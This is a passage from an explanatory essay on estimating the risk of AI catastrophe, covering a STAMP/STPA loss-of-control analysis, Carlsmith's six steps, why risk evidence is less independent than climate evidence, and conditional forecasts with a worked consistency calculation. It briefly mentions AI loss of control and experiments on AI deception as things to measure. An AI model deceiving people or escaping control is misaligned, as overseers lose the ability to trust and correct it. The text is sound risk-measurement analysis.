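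This measurement would settle less than a soot measurement would, because researchers disagree about what very rapid self-improvement would lead to. A shared description of the steps would help. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) adapts a method from safety-critical industries, in which engineers describe a system as a set of controllers and the things they control, then look for ways control could fail. The method can show people where they disagree, as Joe Carlsmith's six steps do, but it does not supply probabilities.

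### Independent lines of evidence

Climate scientists narrowed the range for climate sensitivity by combining several kinds of evidence. Estimates of AI risk are much less independent of one another than that evidence was. Researchers' survey answers, the tournament forecasts and Carlsmith's calculation all draw on many of the same published arguments, so a mistake in those arguments could affect them all. Experiments on how AI systems behave, records of incidents and data on how much control organisations give to AI could be wrong for different reasons, so agreement among them would be more convincing.

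Evidence about AI risk also lacks a common quantity to estimate, whereas each kind of climate evidence helps estimate the same number. An experiment on deception and a survey of how companies use AI measure different things, and combining them requires a theory of how deception and company use each affect the chance of catastrophe. Researchers do not yet agree on such a theory.

### Forecasts that depend on later events

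Conditional forecasts avoid some of these problems because they ask people to say in advance how a particular event would change their minds. Suppose that a forecaster puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5%, gives a certain warning sign a 20% chance of appearing by 2030, and would raise the estimate to 15% if it appeared. To be consistent, the forecaster must lower the estimate if it does not:

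(5% − 0.2 × 15%) / 0.8 = 2.5%

This makes it harder to keep repeating an old number or to treat every outcome as confirmation. The next large group of tournament questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the experts put it at 9%. The result will favour the experts by a factor of nine if he does, and the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.1 if he doesn't. Either way, it will mostly concern AI capabilities. The most and least worried participants largely agreed about near-term events, so organisers will need to find warning signs that the two sides disagree about.

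Forecasters also have to revise their estimates as they said they would. In the survey on AI and biological weapons, the experts said in advance how much a strong AI result on a virology test would raise their estimates, but the next survey went to different people. Asking the original experts again could have shown whether they raised their estimates by that much.
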